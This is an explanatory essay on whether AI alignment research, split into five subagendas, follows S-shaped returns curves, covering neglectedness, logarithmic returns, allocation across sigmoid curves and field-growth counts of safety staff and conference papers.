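# Growth and saturation across AI alignment subagendas, and the limits of a single curve for the field

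## Returns curves, activity curves and the five lines of research

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers and users intend, and continue to do so as they grow more capable. In the early 2010s only a handful of people worked on it. AI companies, universities, government institutes and charities now fund it. Funders and people choosing a career often want to know how far this research has come, because that helps them estimate what one more grant or researcher would achieve. Many of them picture progress as an S-shaped curve, where effort produces little at first, much in the middle, and little again at the end.

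That picture treats alignment as one activity at one point on one curve. But the field consists of several subagendas, or lines of research with their own problems, methods and people, and these may be at quite different points. To judge whether a single curve can describe them all, we need to know what it measures.

### The shapes of a returns curve

A returns curve plots progress on a problem against the total effort people have put into it, measured in money or years of work. Its slope is the marginal value of effort, which is the extra progress from one more unit. Under diminishing returns, the slope falls as effort accumulates, as when a search party covers the most likely ground first. Under increasing returns, the slope rises, as when each new subscriber to a telephone network gives the others someone else to call. An S-shaped curve has increasing returns up to an inflection point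 and diminishing returns after it.

Schilling and Esmundo (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, explain why industrial technologies often follow this course. Improvement is slow at first because developers understand the fundamentals poorly and spend much of their effort finding out which approaches exist. Once they know, they work where the gains are largest, and performance improves quickly. Near the technology's inherent limit, each further gain takes more effort than the last.

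The standard mathematical example is the logistic function, P(x) = L / (1 + e^(−r(x − m))), where x is total effort, P is progress, L is the ceiling, m is the effort at the inflection point and r sets how sharply the curve bends. The slope is rP(1 − P/L), which is greatest when P is half of L. In an invented problem with L = 100, m = 50 and r = 0.1, the next unit of effort adds about 0.18 points of progress after 10 units, 2.5 points after 50, and 0.18 again after 90. A funder who knew only the marginal value could not tell whether the problem was barely started or nearly finished. A large grant would reveal the difference, since 40 more units would add 48 points at the early stage and fewer than 2 at the late one.

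### Set-up costs and critical mass

The curve starts flat for fairly mundane reasons. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, writes about problems that almost nobody works on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He had counted their obscurity as an advantage but came to see it as a drawback too. Newcomers have no earlier work to build on. They probably have to found an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, then raise support from people who have never heard of the issue. By contrast, someone who wants to fund suicide hotlines can give to existing organisations, whose staff already know the work and can teach others.

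Šimčikas called this only a minor argument against new causes, and said the value of learning about them can outweigh it. When a reader asked, he also conceded that some set-up work carries over from neighbouring causes. Animal advocates already know how to lobby legislators, though he doubted that their campaigns against large companies would work for baitfish. Set-up work should carry over within AI alignment too, so a subagenda that can borrow software and trained people from ordinary machine learning should start further along than one that has to invent its own mathematics.

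Oesterheld (2017) suggested in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the first $10,000 in most cause areas probably goes on prioritisation, organising, or interventions that later turn out to be poor choices. Ben Todd of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued that a small charity's fifth employee can easily add more than its fourth, because larger staffs can specialise and spread fixed costs.

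People often call the point at which returns pick up "critical mass", a phrase from nuclear physics that suggests a sudden jump at a threshold. Kenna and Berche (2010) tried to measure it in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*. In their model, the strength of a group of N researchers is the sum of what individuals contribute, aN, and what collaborating pairs contribute, bN(N − 1)/2, so quality per head rises with every arrival. Beyond some size, N_c, people can no longer work closely with all their colleagues. The group then breaks into subgroups, and quality per head rises much more slowly or stops rising. Kenna and Berche define critical mass as N_c/2. Between that size and N_c, an extra researcher adds more to the group than they would to a group already past N_c.

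Kenna and Berche fitted the model to the grades that expert panels gave British university groups in 2008. They estimated a critical mass of two or fewer for pure mathematics, about 6 for applied mathematics and about 13 for physics. For computer science, three values fitted about equally well, roughly 6, 16 and 25, and they concluded that the discipline combines several sub-disciplines with their own ways of working. Quality does not jump at the critical size in any of these subjects. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015) describes the transition as barely noticeable.

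These figures cover groups within a single university, so they give a reason to put researchers together. There is less evidence on whether a whole research problem yields increasing returns. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) compares the number of papers with the number of authors in physics, mathematics and economics. Papers per author rise very slightly as a field gains authors. The effect is much stronger in cities, where patents grow with population to the power 1.27, so a city twice as large produces about 2.4 times as many patents. Paper counts also measure output, which may or may not amount to progress.

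### Where the neglectedness heuristic fails

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has often used the neglectedness heuristic, which favors problems that few people work on and little money goes to, other things being equal. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is the usual statement of this heuristic. It expresses the good that an extra person or dollar does as the product of three factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person or dollar increases the resources, so it is high when the existing total is small.

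The case for the rule is that people take the best opportunities first and leave worse ones to those who come later. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If progress is k ln(x), where x is the resources invested, the slope is k/x. The rule is then exactly right, because a problem with a tenth of the resources offers ten times the progress per extra dollar.

On the steepening part of an S-shaped curve, neglectedness is a misleading guide because the next unit of effort produces more progress on the less neglected problem. In the invented example above, a problem that has received 10 units of effort is five times as neglected as one that has received 50, yet the next unit produces about a fourteenth as much progress.

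MichaelStJules, commenting on Šimčikas's post, observed that the formula still holds on paper because set-up costs appear as low solvability. Šimčikas agreed that the product is true by definition, but answered that people use the rule casually, without making this correction, and that the model breaks for a cause with no resources at all, because the percentage increase is infinite. *Against neglectedness* objects more broadly that diminishing returns is a hypothesis about how people working on related parts of a problem get on, and should not be "hard-coded into our very definition of problem-solving". Oesterheld traces part of the confusion to the word "neglected". Some people call a cause neglected when more resources would allow promising work to go ahead, which is what a funder wants to know. Others mean that society cares too little about it, or that few people and dollars go to it.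 Those are easier to measure, but estimating the value of the next dollar from them requires knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve.

As a practical fix, MichaelStJules also proposed judging a cause by the investment one is prepared to make. Set-up costs may use up all of a small grant but only part of a large one.

80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns might hold "at very small scales" within a problem area, but it doubts even that, because early work also yields information about whether the problem is worth pursuing. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within organisations, and the weak effect in the data on papers and authors fits that view. The reply is persuasive for alignment as a whole, which is no longer very small, but less so for a subagenda with a few dozen researchers.

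Šimčikas added to his post a quotation from Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, who rejects plain diminishing returns and says, "It's actually an S curve." The quotation comes from a conversation about war between great powers in Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*. MacAskill said that people lose interest in that cause because they cannot think what they would do about it, and he took their puzzlement as a sign that the cause lies on the early part of its curve. He used AI as an illustration, saying that people would not know where to begin there either if nobody had ever invested in the subject or discussed it. He offered no measurement of AI safety research, but he did think that the community had already built infrastructure for AI work, which puts that work past the flat start of the curve.

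Another reader of Šimčikas's post, using the name Arepo, disagreed in July 2021 and placed AI research "still at the far left end of the graph", arguing that nobody was yet building anything like dangerous AI, so papers only informed more papers. That premise has not held up well. Still, two people using the same curve had placed the same field at different points on it within eighteen months, and neither specified which part of the field they meant.

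### The five subagendas

Preference learning trains a model on human judgements of its behaviour. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the first model to score well by those predictions. Much of the helpfulness and tone of chat assistants comes from this training.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers in the network, so even its developers cannot read off how it reaches an answer. Researchers look for the internal structures behind a given behaviour, hoping to detect, for example, when a model asserts a statement that it internally represents as false.

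Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how they tend to behave. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, while others test for deception or disregard of instructions. Companies and governments use the results when deciding whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs.

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise work that is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. One proposal has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and another has one model criticise a second model's work. Supervision gets harder as the models being supervised become more capable.

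Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on goal-directed systems in general. Its researchers ask what it means for a system to have a goal, how such a system should reason about itself, and whether it could have reason to accept correction. Their results are mostly definitions, theorems and statements of unsolved problems, and they depend little on any particular model.

A single returns curve for all five lines of research would need a common unit for its vertical axis, and no obvious unit measures both a theorem about self-reference and a better-behaved chat assistant.

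### Activity, progress and marginal value

Even for a single subagenda, an S-curve can represent three different things. An activity curve shows papers, people or money per year over time. A returns curve shows progress against cumulative effort, and its slope is marginal value. The speed of progress equals marginal value times activity: dP/dt = P′(x) × dx/dt, where P is progress and x is cumulative effort. Suppose spending on a problem doubles every year while each dollar buys half as much progress as it did the year before. Progress then continues at a constant pace, and anyone who looked only at activity, marginal value or progress would get the wrong idea of the other two.

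Schilling and Esmundo give the same warning about technologies. Engineers often plot performance against time, which is harmless while effort stays constant. When effort changes, the curve may appear to flatten too soon or not at all. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) replaces time with the total number of authors. Articles and authors grow irregularly over the years, but articles follow a simple power law when plotted against authors. This puts a measure of effort on the horizontal axis, though the vertical axis still shows output.

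Activity curves are easier to obtain than returns curves. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) measured them for 72 fields in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, using about 1.46 million articles posted up to 2018 on arXiv, an open repository for research papers. Each curve shows the share of each year's articles that carried the field's tag. The shares rise fairly fast, peak once and decline more slowly, and a standard two-parameter curve fits 66 of the 72 fields well.

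This regularity is weaker evidence about a growing field than it seems. Singh and colleagues kept only fields with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and a peak at least three years from either end of the data, which removed 103 of 175. A field that had not yet peaked could not enter the sample, so the result can't be used to estimate how likely such a field is to decline. A field's share of the repository can also fall while its number of papers grows. The repository doubled in size every six years, so a field whose papers increased by 5 per cent a year would lose about 6 per cent of its share annually.

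Singh and colleagues found that papers published before activity peaked drew the most citations, even when counting only the first five years after publication. Attention per paper can therefore fall while the number of papers is still rising. Citations are a loose proxy for progress, since later authors cite early papers partly because those papers came first.

A subject's progress can follow an S-curve over time even when every paper contributes equally. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes Nowakowska's model, in which a subject takes N papers to exhaust. The number of papers next year is proportional to the number this year and to the number still unwritten: x_(t+1) ∝ x_t(N − x_1 − … − x_t). Yearly output rises, peaks and falls, so the running total traces an S. If every paper advances the subject equally, the returns curve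 is a straight line until the subject runs out, and the S-curve over time comes entirely from changes in yearly output.

### Four meanings of "saturated"

Saturation is the flattening of a curve near its ceiling. People who call a line of research saturated may be referring to any of four curves.

They may mean that activity has levelled off, with papers, staff or budgets no longer growing. This is a change in inputs, which a hiring freeze alone could cause.

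People who call a line of research saturated may mean that its method has reached its ceiling. That judgement is riskier than it looks, because the true limit is rarely known in advance. Schilling and Esmundo retell a case from the disk-drive industry. In 1979 IBM believed it had reached the maximum recording density of disks coated with ferrite oxide, and moved to another technology. Hitachi and Fujitsu stayed with ferrite oxide and eventually reached eight times that density.

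A measure can also reach its upper limit. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a maximum score, and once models approach that maximum, their scores no longer separate good models from better ones. Similarly, in the British grading exercise that Kenna and Berche used, a group with all its work in the top category cannot score higher, however much it improves. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare describes the S-curve as a tool for asking questions, including which performance measure to plot, and not as a "magic forecasting tool".

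Lastly, the problem itself may be solved. This is the only case in which it follows that further work on the problem would achieve nothing. When a method or benchmark reaches its ceiling, that is a reason to look for another method or build a harder benchmark, not a reason for a funder to leave the subject.

### When paper counts fall or soar

If the number of papers in a subagenda falls for several years, the line may be finished, as in Nowakowska's model, and the marginal value of more work is then close to zero. Or researchers may have abandoned the line because they expected it to stall, in which case the marginal value of more work is unknown and could be high. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* (1992) reports that a lack of progress in a conventional technology may result from a forecast of maturity rather than prompt it. A funder who withdraws after seeing a curve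 flatten can likewise cause the stall they thought had already happened.

The work may also have continued under another name. Singh and colleagues identify fields by the tags that authors choose, so if a new tag became fashionable, one field would appear to decline and another to emerge. Something similar happens when a safety topic becomes part of ordinary machine learning, as much of preference learning has. Or funding may have run out while good projects remained, in which case the next grant would achieve more than usual. A count alone cannot distinguish these cases. That requires finding out whether the original problem still matters to anyone, where the authors went, and what they would do with more funding.

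A rapidly rising count of papers is no easier to interpret. Arepo complained about papers that merely inform more papers. Whether or not that complaint was fair in 2021, a literature can grow for years on its own questions without making any AI system safer. But years that seem futile could also be the set-up phase of a valuable line of research. Another commenter under Šimčikas's post, matthewp, pointed out that an S-shaped curve may stay almost flat until investment is extraordinarily large, however high it later climbs. During that flat stretch, the count of papers looks the same whether or not returns will later rise.

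Collaboration patterns may offer a faint clue to whether a field is sound. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* reports that in virtually every field it covers, links between co-authors grew faster than the number of authors, typically as that number raised to a power between 1.05 and 1.38. The one exception was cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature, where links grew only in proportion to authors. One discredited field is little evidence, and a close-knit community can still be wrong. A stronger sign for an alignment subagenda would be a developer changing how it trained or released a model because of a paper's result, which paper counts don't record.

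## What happens when several curves are added into one

Even if a single unit could measure progress on both theorems and chat assistants, adding up the progress of several lines of research would hide much of what a funder needs to know. In an invented example, a field has three lines that each follow the logistic function 100/(1 + e^(−(x − m)/10)). They differ only in the inflection point m, which is 20 for the easy line, 50 for the medium one and 80 for the hard one. Each line has received 50 units.

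| Line | m | Progress so far | Marginal value | Gain from 20 more units | Gain from 40 more units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 95.3 | 0.45 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 50 | 50.0 | 2.5 | 38.1 | 48.2 |
| Hard | 80 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 22.2 | 68.4 |

Together the lines have produced 150 of a possible 300 points. If funders always split effort equally, the summed curve is also at an inflection point, because the easy line is flattening as fast as the hard one is steepening. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the field was halfway up its curve and at its most productive. That is true of the medium line, but the easy line is nearly finished and the hard line has barely started.

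The slope of the total is also a poor guide to the individual lines. One more unit of effort, split equally among the three, adds about 1.13 points, which isn't the marginal value of any of them. The total curve bends only very slightly at its inflection point. As effort rises from 20 to 80 units per line, the return on an additional unit of total effort stays between 0.99 and 1.13, so real data with some noise would probably look like a straight line.

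Looking at the lines separately helps, but comparing their marginal values isn't enough. The easy and hard lines have the same marginal value, even though 20 more units would add about 4 points to the easy line and 22 to the hard one. A funder who must put a whole grant into one line would do best with the medium line if the grant is under 30 units and the hard line if it is over 30.

### No curve without an allocation rule

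The summed curve in this example depended on an equal split. Without a rule for dividing effort, the field has no single curve relating progress to total effort, because the same total can produce very different amounts of progress. Splitting 150 units equally among the easy, medium and hard lines produces 150 points. A 50/100/0 split produces about 195, and the best possible split, 60/90/0, produces 196. Putting all 150 units into the easy line produces only 101.

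A change in the allocation rule can therefore bend the field's curve while every line's own curve stays the same. Suppose the field is at 50/50/50 and receives another 30 units. If they all go to the easy line, they add 4.5 points, and the field looks saturated. If they all go to the medium line, they add 45, and the field appears to be taking off. An observer with only the totals could not tell whether the bend came from the allocation or from the lines' own curves.

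Adding the lines together is also an assumption. Rao (2026), in *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation*, considers how a learner should divide practice among several skills. If every skill has the same steadily diminishing returns, the learner should practise all of them equally when the skills add up, but should practise only one when only the best one counts. Alignment might resemble the second case if one reliable method were enough to make AI systems safe. And if one line needs another's results, a sum of separate curves omits that dependence.

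### The law of logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a respectable argument that a whole field does have a predictable curve, in a series of posts on how to prioritise research. His "law of logarithmic returns" applies to areas that contain many disparate problems, such as a research field or a programme of lobbying for related policy changes. He argued that progress in these areas tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, at least over a reasonable range, so each doubling of total effort produces about the same amount of progress.

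The neglectedness heuristic is exactly right for this curve, which has no inflection point. Cotton-Barratt considered it an advantage that users don't need to know how far a field has progressed. If the law held for alignment, much of the debate about the field's position on an S-curve would be irrelevant.

In his model, every problem has a difficulty, which is the work needed to solve it, and yields a benefit once solved. The problems are one-off and not too similar. Their difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are not systematically worth more or less than easy ones. Finally, the benefits are not too heavy-tailed, meaning that no discovery is worth so much more than the next biggest that it makes the curve change abruptly.

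To see how the logarithm arises, suppose there are ten problems that each take about 1 unit of resources to solve, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. Solving the easiest group takes about 10 units, the middle group 100 and the hardest group 1,000. Since difficulty and benefit are unrelated, each group provides about the same benefit. The field therefore needs roughly ten times as many resources for each new group to gain the same benefit.

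That calculation assumes that people solve the easiest problems first, as they would if they knew the difficulties but not the benefits. Cotton-Barratt also considered people who know both, and start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the resources required, and people who know neither, and divide their resources equally among all the problems at once. Real researchers know something in between, so their results should fall between those two cases. He found approximately logarithmic returns under all three assumptions, though working on all the problems at once departs most from that pattern.

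His main numerical example has 100 problems of equal benefit. The first takes 1 unit of resources and each of the others takes 5 per cent more than the one before, so the hardest takes 125. The whole set takes about 2,600 units (Cotton-Barratt's own figure, 2,484, leaves out the hardest problem). The table compares his results for parallel work with what researchers would achieve by taking the same problems easiest first, which is the best possible order when benefits are equal.

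| Units spent | Problems solved in parallel | Problems solved easiest first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 94 |

Under exactly logarithmic returns, the marginal value after 1,000 units would be a fifth of what it was after 200, but in parallel work it is about a quarter. Marginal value should then halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but it falls only by a factor of about 1.4. When Cotton-Barratt doubled the number of problems to 200 and kept the 5 per cent steps in difficulty, which widened the range, the factor rose to 1.9, close to the expected 2.

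The discrepancy arises because people working in parallel spread their effort over fewer problems as they solve them. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens often, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it settles. He suggested the classification of finite simple groups, a very large but finite project in mathematics, as a possible exception.

He also warned that the approximation can fail, "particularly towards the beginning or end of a field". The 100-problem example shows both failures. In parallel work, nobody solves anything until every problem has received 1 unit, so the first 99 units produce no results, although under the logarithmic law they should be the most productive. By 2,000 units only 19 problems remain, and the law fits poorly again. The law is therefore least reliable when a field is just starting or nearly saturated, the two possibilities people ask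 about in alignment.

### Whether five large lines meet the assumptions

Five lines are too few for their irregularities to average out. Their benefits may also be very unequal. If supervising highly capable systems turned out to be the decisive problem, solving it could be worth more than everything else combined, and Cotton-Barratt excluded such cases from the law.

For a field that depends on one big discovery, he recommended a model from an earlier post about a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose the problem will take between a and b units of work, and the solution is equally likely to come during any doubling of work within that range. The chance of having solved it by z units is then ln(z/a)/ln(b/a). If the range runs from 10 units to 10,000, each doubling adds about ten percentage points to that chance.

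These are again logarithmic returns, but only in expectation, because each problem goes from unsolved to solved in a single jump. In a field with hundreds of problems, the jumps merge into a curve that people can observe as work proceeds. If there are only five, a funder may reasonably expect logarithmic returns beforehand and then see nothing like a logarithmic curve.

Difficulty and benefit may well be related too. The hardest alignment problems plausibly concern the most capable systems, where failure would do the most harm. In the example with three groups of ten, suppose the benefit of solving a problem rose tenfold along with the effort required. Each unit of effort would then produce the same amount of progress at every stage, and returns would not diminish until the problems ran out.

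The lines of research are also correlated. A change in how developers build AI systems could make interpretability, evaluations and oversight harder all at once, so faster progress than expected in one line would not reliably offset slower progress in another. Strong correlation does support a single judgement about the field in one respect. If all the lines had the same curve and had received the same effort, their sum would have the same shape, and "halfway up" would be true of every line.

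Returns could still be logarithmic at a finer scale. A line of research such as interpretability contains many small, fairly separate questions of very different difficulty, and Cotton-Barratt's assumptions fit those questions better than they fit the five lines.

### Maximizing a sum of sigmoids

Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, give a general treatment of the allocation problem, without assuming that there are many parts. They call a continuous function on an interval sigmoidal if it is convex (steepening) up to some point and concave (flattening) beyond it, and they also allow functions that are convex or concave throughout. The task is to choose amounts x₁, …, xₙ that maximize f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) within limits such as a fixed total budget. A political campaign dividing money among groups of voters faces this problem, as does a funder dividing money among lines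 of research.

Their method replaces each S-shaped curve with its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never passes below it. One can picture a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. If the interval starts at l, the string runs straight from there to a tangent point w, which lies beyond the inflection point, and follows the original curve from then on:

f̂(x) = f(l) + (x − l)(f(w) − f(l))/(w − l) for x ≤ w, and f̂(x) = f(x) for x ≥ w.

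For the medium line in the invented field, the tangent point from zero effort is at about 68 units. The straight part rises by 1.25 points per unit, the best average return possible for that line at any budget. The easy line reaches its tangent point at 29 units with an average of 2.0 points per unit, and the hard line at 102 units with an average of 0.88. For someone starting from nothing, these averages rank the lines much better than the slopes at zero, which reflect only the flat beginnings of the curves.

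The envelope also explains a pattern in one of Udell and Boyd's examples, where a bidder divides a budget among 36 goods and the chance of winning each is an S-shaped function of the bid. For nearly every good, the best bid was either nothing or enough to get past the steepening part of the curve and into the concave part.

Udell and Boyd prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, finding values of 0 or 1 that satisfy a set of linear equations. They let each variable x range from 0 to 1 and add x(x − 1) to the total for each one. This term is zero at 0 and 1 and negative in between, so the highest possible total is zero if and only if the equations have a solution made up of 0s and 1s. A quick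 method for sigmoids would therefore solve the older problem too.

That proof allows any number of linear constraints, while a funder may have only one. Agrali and Geunes (2009), in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, show that a single limited budget is enough to make the problem NP-hard. A simple case in Rao's paper shows why. If each skill is worth nothing until practice reaches a threshold, and has a fixed value after that, the learner has to find the most valuable set of skills whose thresholds fit within the budget. This is the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about choosing which objects to pack under a weight limit when they have different weights and values.

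The hardness result matters less for alignment than it may seem. In Udell and Boyd's bidding example, their algorithm came within 0.01 of the best total after solving 17 simplified problems. With 500 goods it needed only two on average, though they required less accuracy there. Five research lines allow only 32 choices of which to fund, and a spreadsheet could compare them all. The practical obstacle is that nobody knows the five curves, and estimating them from data is a separate difficulty.

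### Why a well-allocated field looks concave

Suppose two funded lines of research are both on the steepening parts of their curves. Moving a unit of funding from the line with the lower slope to the one with the higher slope raises the total, because the gain exceeds the loss. The move also widens the gap between the slopes, so moving the next unit helps even more. If the slopes start out equal, a move in either direction starts the same process. Further moves keep raising the total at least until one line has no funding left or the other has passed its inflection point.

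Splitting 80 units equally between two copies of the medium line produces 54 points in total. A 30/50 split produces 62, and giving all 80 units to one copy produces 96.

The best allocation leaves at most one line of research partway up the convex part of its curve, where returns are increasing. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, reach the same conclusion with calculus, showing that two projects on the convex parts of their curves are at a local minimum of the total. Srivastava and Bullo, in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, make the stronger claim that every funded item is past its inflection point unless that point lies beyond the whole budget. "At most one" is the safer rule, because Bobtcheff and colleagues give an example in which the best plan leaves one project with a small amount, below its inflection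 point, while the other is well beyond its own.

Srivastava and Bullo conclude that when all the curves are identical, the best plan divides the budget equally among some number of items and gives the rest nothing. With three copies of the medium line and 150 units, funding two at 75 each produces about 186 points, while funding all three at 50 each produces 150. Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis (2022), in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives*, study symmetric S-curves with a cap on what each item can receive. They prove that at least one best plan gives each item nothing, its cap, or one shared amount in between.

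The field's total looks concave because of this all-or-nothing pattern. A planner starting from nothing can fund the lines roughly in order of their best average return, taking each one to about its tangent point before moving to the next. Each S-curve then adds a nearly straight segment to the total, and each segment is less steep than the last. Once every line has reached its tangent point, further money goes to lines that are all flattening. At a coarse scale, the total bends downwards throughout, even though every line began with increasing returns.

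The best achievable total can fall short of the total given by the envelopes, but the largest possible shortfall becomes a smaller share of the maximum possible progress as the number of similar lines grows. Udell and Boyd (2018), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, show that with one shared budget, the shortfall is no more than the largest gap between any single curve and its own envelope, however many curves there are. For the medium line that gap is at most 27 points, which is 9 per cent of the maximum possible progress in a field of three such lines and less than 0.3 per cent in a field of a hundred.

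The bound is closely related to the Shapley–Folkman lemma, a geometric result that first appeared in work on markets. Roughly, the lemma limits how irregular a sum of irregular shapes can be, and the limit stops growing once there are enough shapes. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (Dey and Xu, 2026) shows that for smooth functions the irregularity of the total can disappear altogether as the number of parts grows.

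A hundred copies of the medium line show why. If the budget is enough to bring 50 of them to their tangent points with 34 units left over, it is best to divide the leftover units among those 50. Each is then slightly beyond its most efficient level, and the total is 1 point below the 4,342 that the envelopes give.

The envelope can be badly misleading when the budget is small or there are only a few lines. Fravel and colleagues note that it can be an arbitrarily poor approximation. For example, spending 20 units on the medium line produces fewer than 5 points of progress, but the envelope shows nearly 26. This is consistent with Udell and Boyd's result, which limits the error in points. An error of 21 points is negligible in a total of several thousand, but here it is more than four times the actual progress.

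With only three lines in the field, the steps remain visible even under perfect allocation. Up to 70 units, the best plan puts everything into the easy line, and by the end another unit adds less than 0.07 points. Just past 70 units, the best plan gives about 20 to the easy line and 50 to the medium one, and the value of another unit jumps to 2.5 points. The same thing happens at about 170 units, when the hard line becomes worth funding, so the field appears to saturate twice and recovers both times.

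Bobtcheff and colleagues find similar reversals. For two identical projects, the total under the best plan can steepen, flatten, steepen again and then flatten for good. In an example with two different projects, a low budget goes entirely to the smaller project, a higher one goes entirely to the larger project, and a still higher one is split between them.

These plans require a planner who can divide the whole budget afresh at each size. A research field cannot do that, because nobody can move years of past work from one line to another. Its money also comes from separate funders and arrives gradually, and new researchers take time to train. Several lines may therefore be partway up their curves at once, either because funders have spread their money too thinly or because the lines are still growing toward a sensible size.

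Past spending can also make a field look saturated when it isn't. Suppose funders have put 70 units into the easy line and nothing into the other two. The next unit would now add less than 0.07 points in any line, so a funder testing the field with small grants would conclude that it was exhausted. But committing 68 units to the medium line would add about 85 points.

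## What field-wide counts show and what they hide

The last section used invented curves because nobody has measured the real ones. People have counted staff, papers and grants, which are measures of activity. Three datasets from 2025 and 2026 cover much of this activity, and all of them show AI safety growing fast, though at very different rates. In these datasets, "safety" usually covers more than alignment, including work on deliberate misuse and on attacks against models.

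### People at safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists about 70 organisations that do technical safety research and estimates the full-time staff of each. The active organisations had an estimated 604 full-time staff in September 2025. An earlier version gave 620, but it listed one organisation twice. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. An exponential curve fitted to the technical staff figures since 2010 rises by 21 per cent a year, doubling about every three and a half years.

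The staff numbers are guesses from websites and published work. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, replied that the total really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics who do similar research under another name, and several Chinese groups. The list gives the centre 10 people, but the researcher would have put 18.

Figures for the AI companies are just as rough. McAleese estimates 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, though one reader put DeepMind's safety team above 40. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, also started from a rough estimate of company staffing and wrote that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

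Another reader thought the 2025 figures made the staff curve look more like an S-curve than an exponential. McAleese answered that the year wasn't over, so the data lacked organisations that had yet to open. That is probably part of the reason, but the method tends to flatten the end of the curve even in a complete year, because it counts each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding. If Anthropic, founded in 2021, hires ten more safety researchers, the count for every year from 2021 onwards rises by ten, and the curve gets no steeper at the end. The newest organisations are mostly still small. Those founded in 2023 account for 136 people on the list, those from 2024 for 83, and those from 2025 for 24.

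The same assumption inflates the early years. The curve shows about 50 people in 2015, but someone who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most. Because the curve is too high in the early years and hides recent growth, it probably understates how fast these organisations have grown. McAleese's separate estimates of 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26 per cent a year, although the later list is also more thorough.

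### Papers at the main conferences

The second dataset, published in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, separating AI safety from neighbouring classes such as ethics and fairness, and labelled 2,328 as safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
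|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers increased 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, partly because machine learning itself grew. The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall, and safety's share of them rose 25-fold.

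Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a very similar rise at ten conferences, from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. This agreement is some evidence that the sorting is reliable, but the two counts aren't independent. About 60 per cent of Silva's 69,290 papers come from the same three conferences, and both counts used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract.

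The last row of the table, 2026, is also incomplete because it leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. Without NeurIPS, safety papers appear to have grown only 1.3-fold in 2026, after doubling in 2025. The share of papers about safety depends much less on the missing conference, and it rose by about as many percentage points as in 2025. By Silva's count, NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers in 2025. If it accepts as many in 2026 and 8.3 per cent of them are about safety, that will add about 440 safety papers, and the total will have nearly doubled again.

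The compilers also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. "Red-teaming" means attacking a model to find its faults, "control" means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned, and "model organisms" are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them.

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
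| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

These totals don't show how the mix of subdomains changed. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Numbers in the table may also be small because the conference count excludes preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

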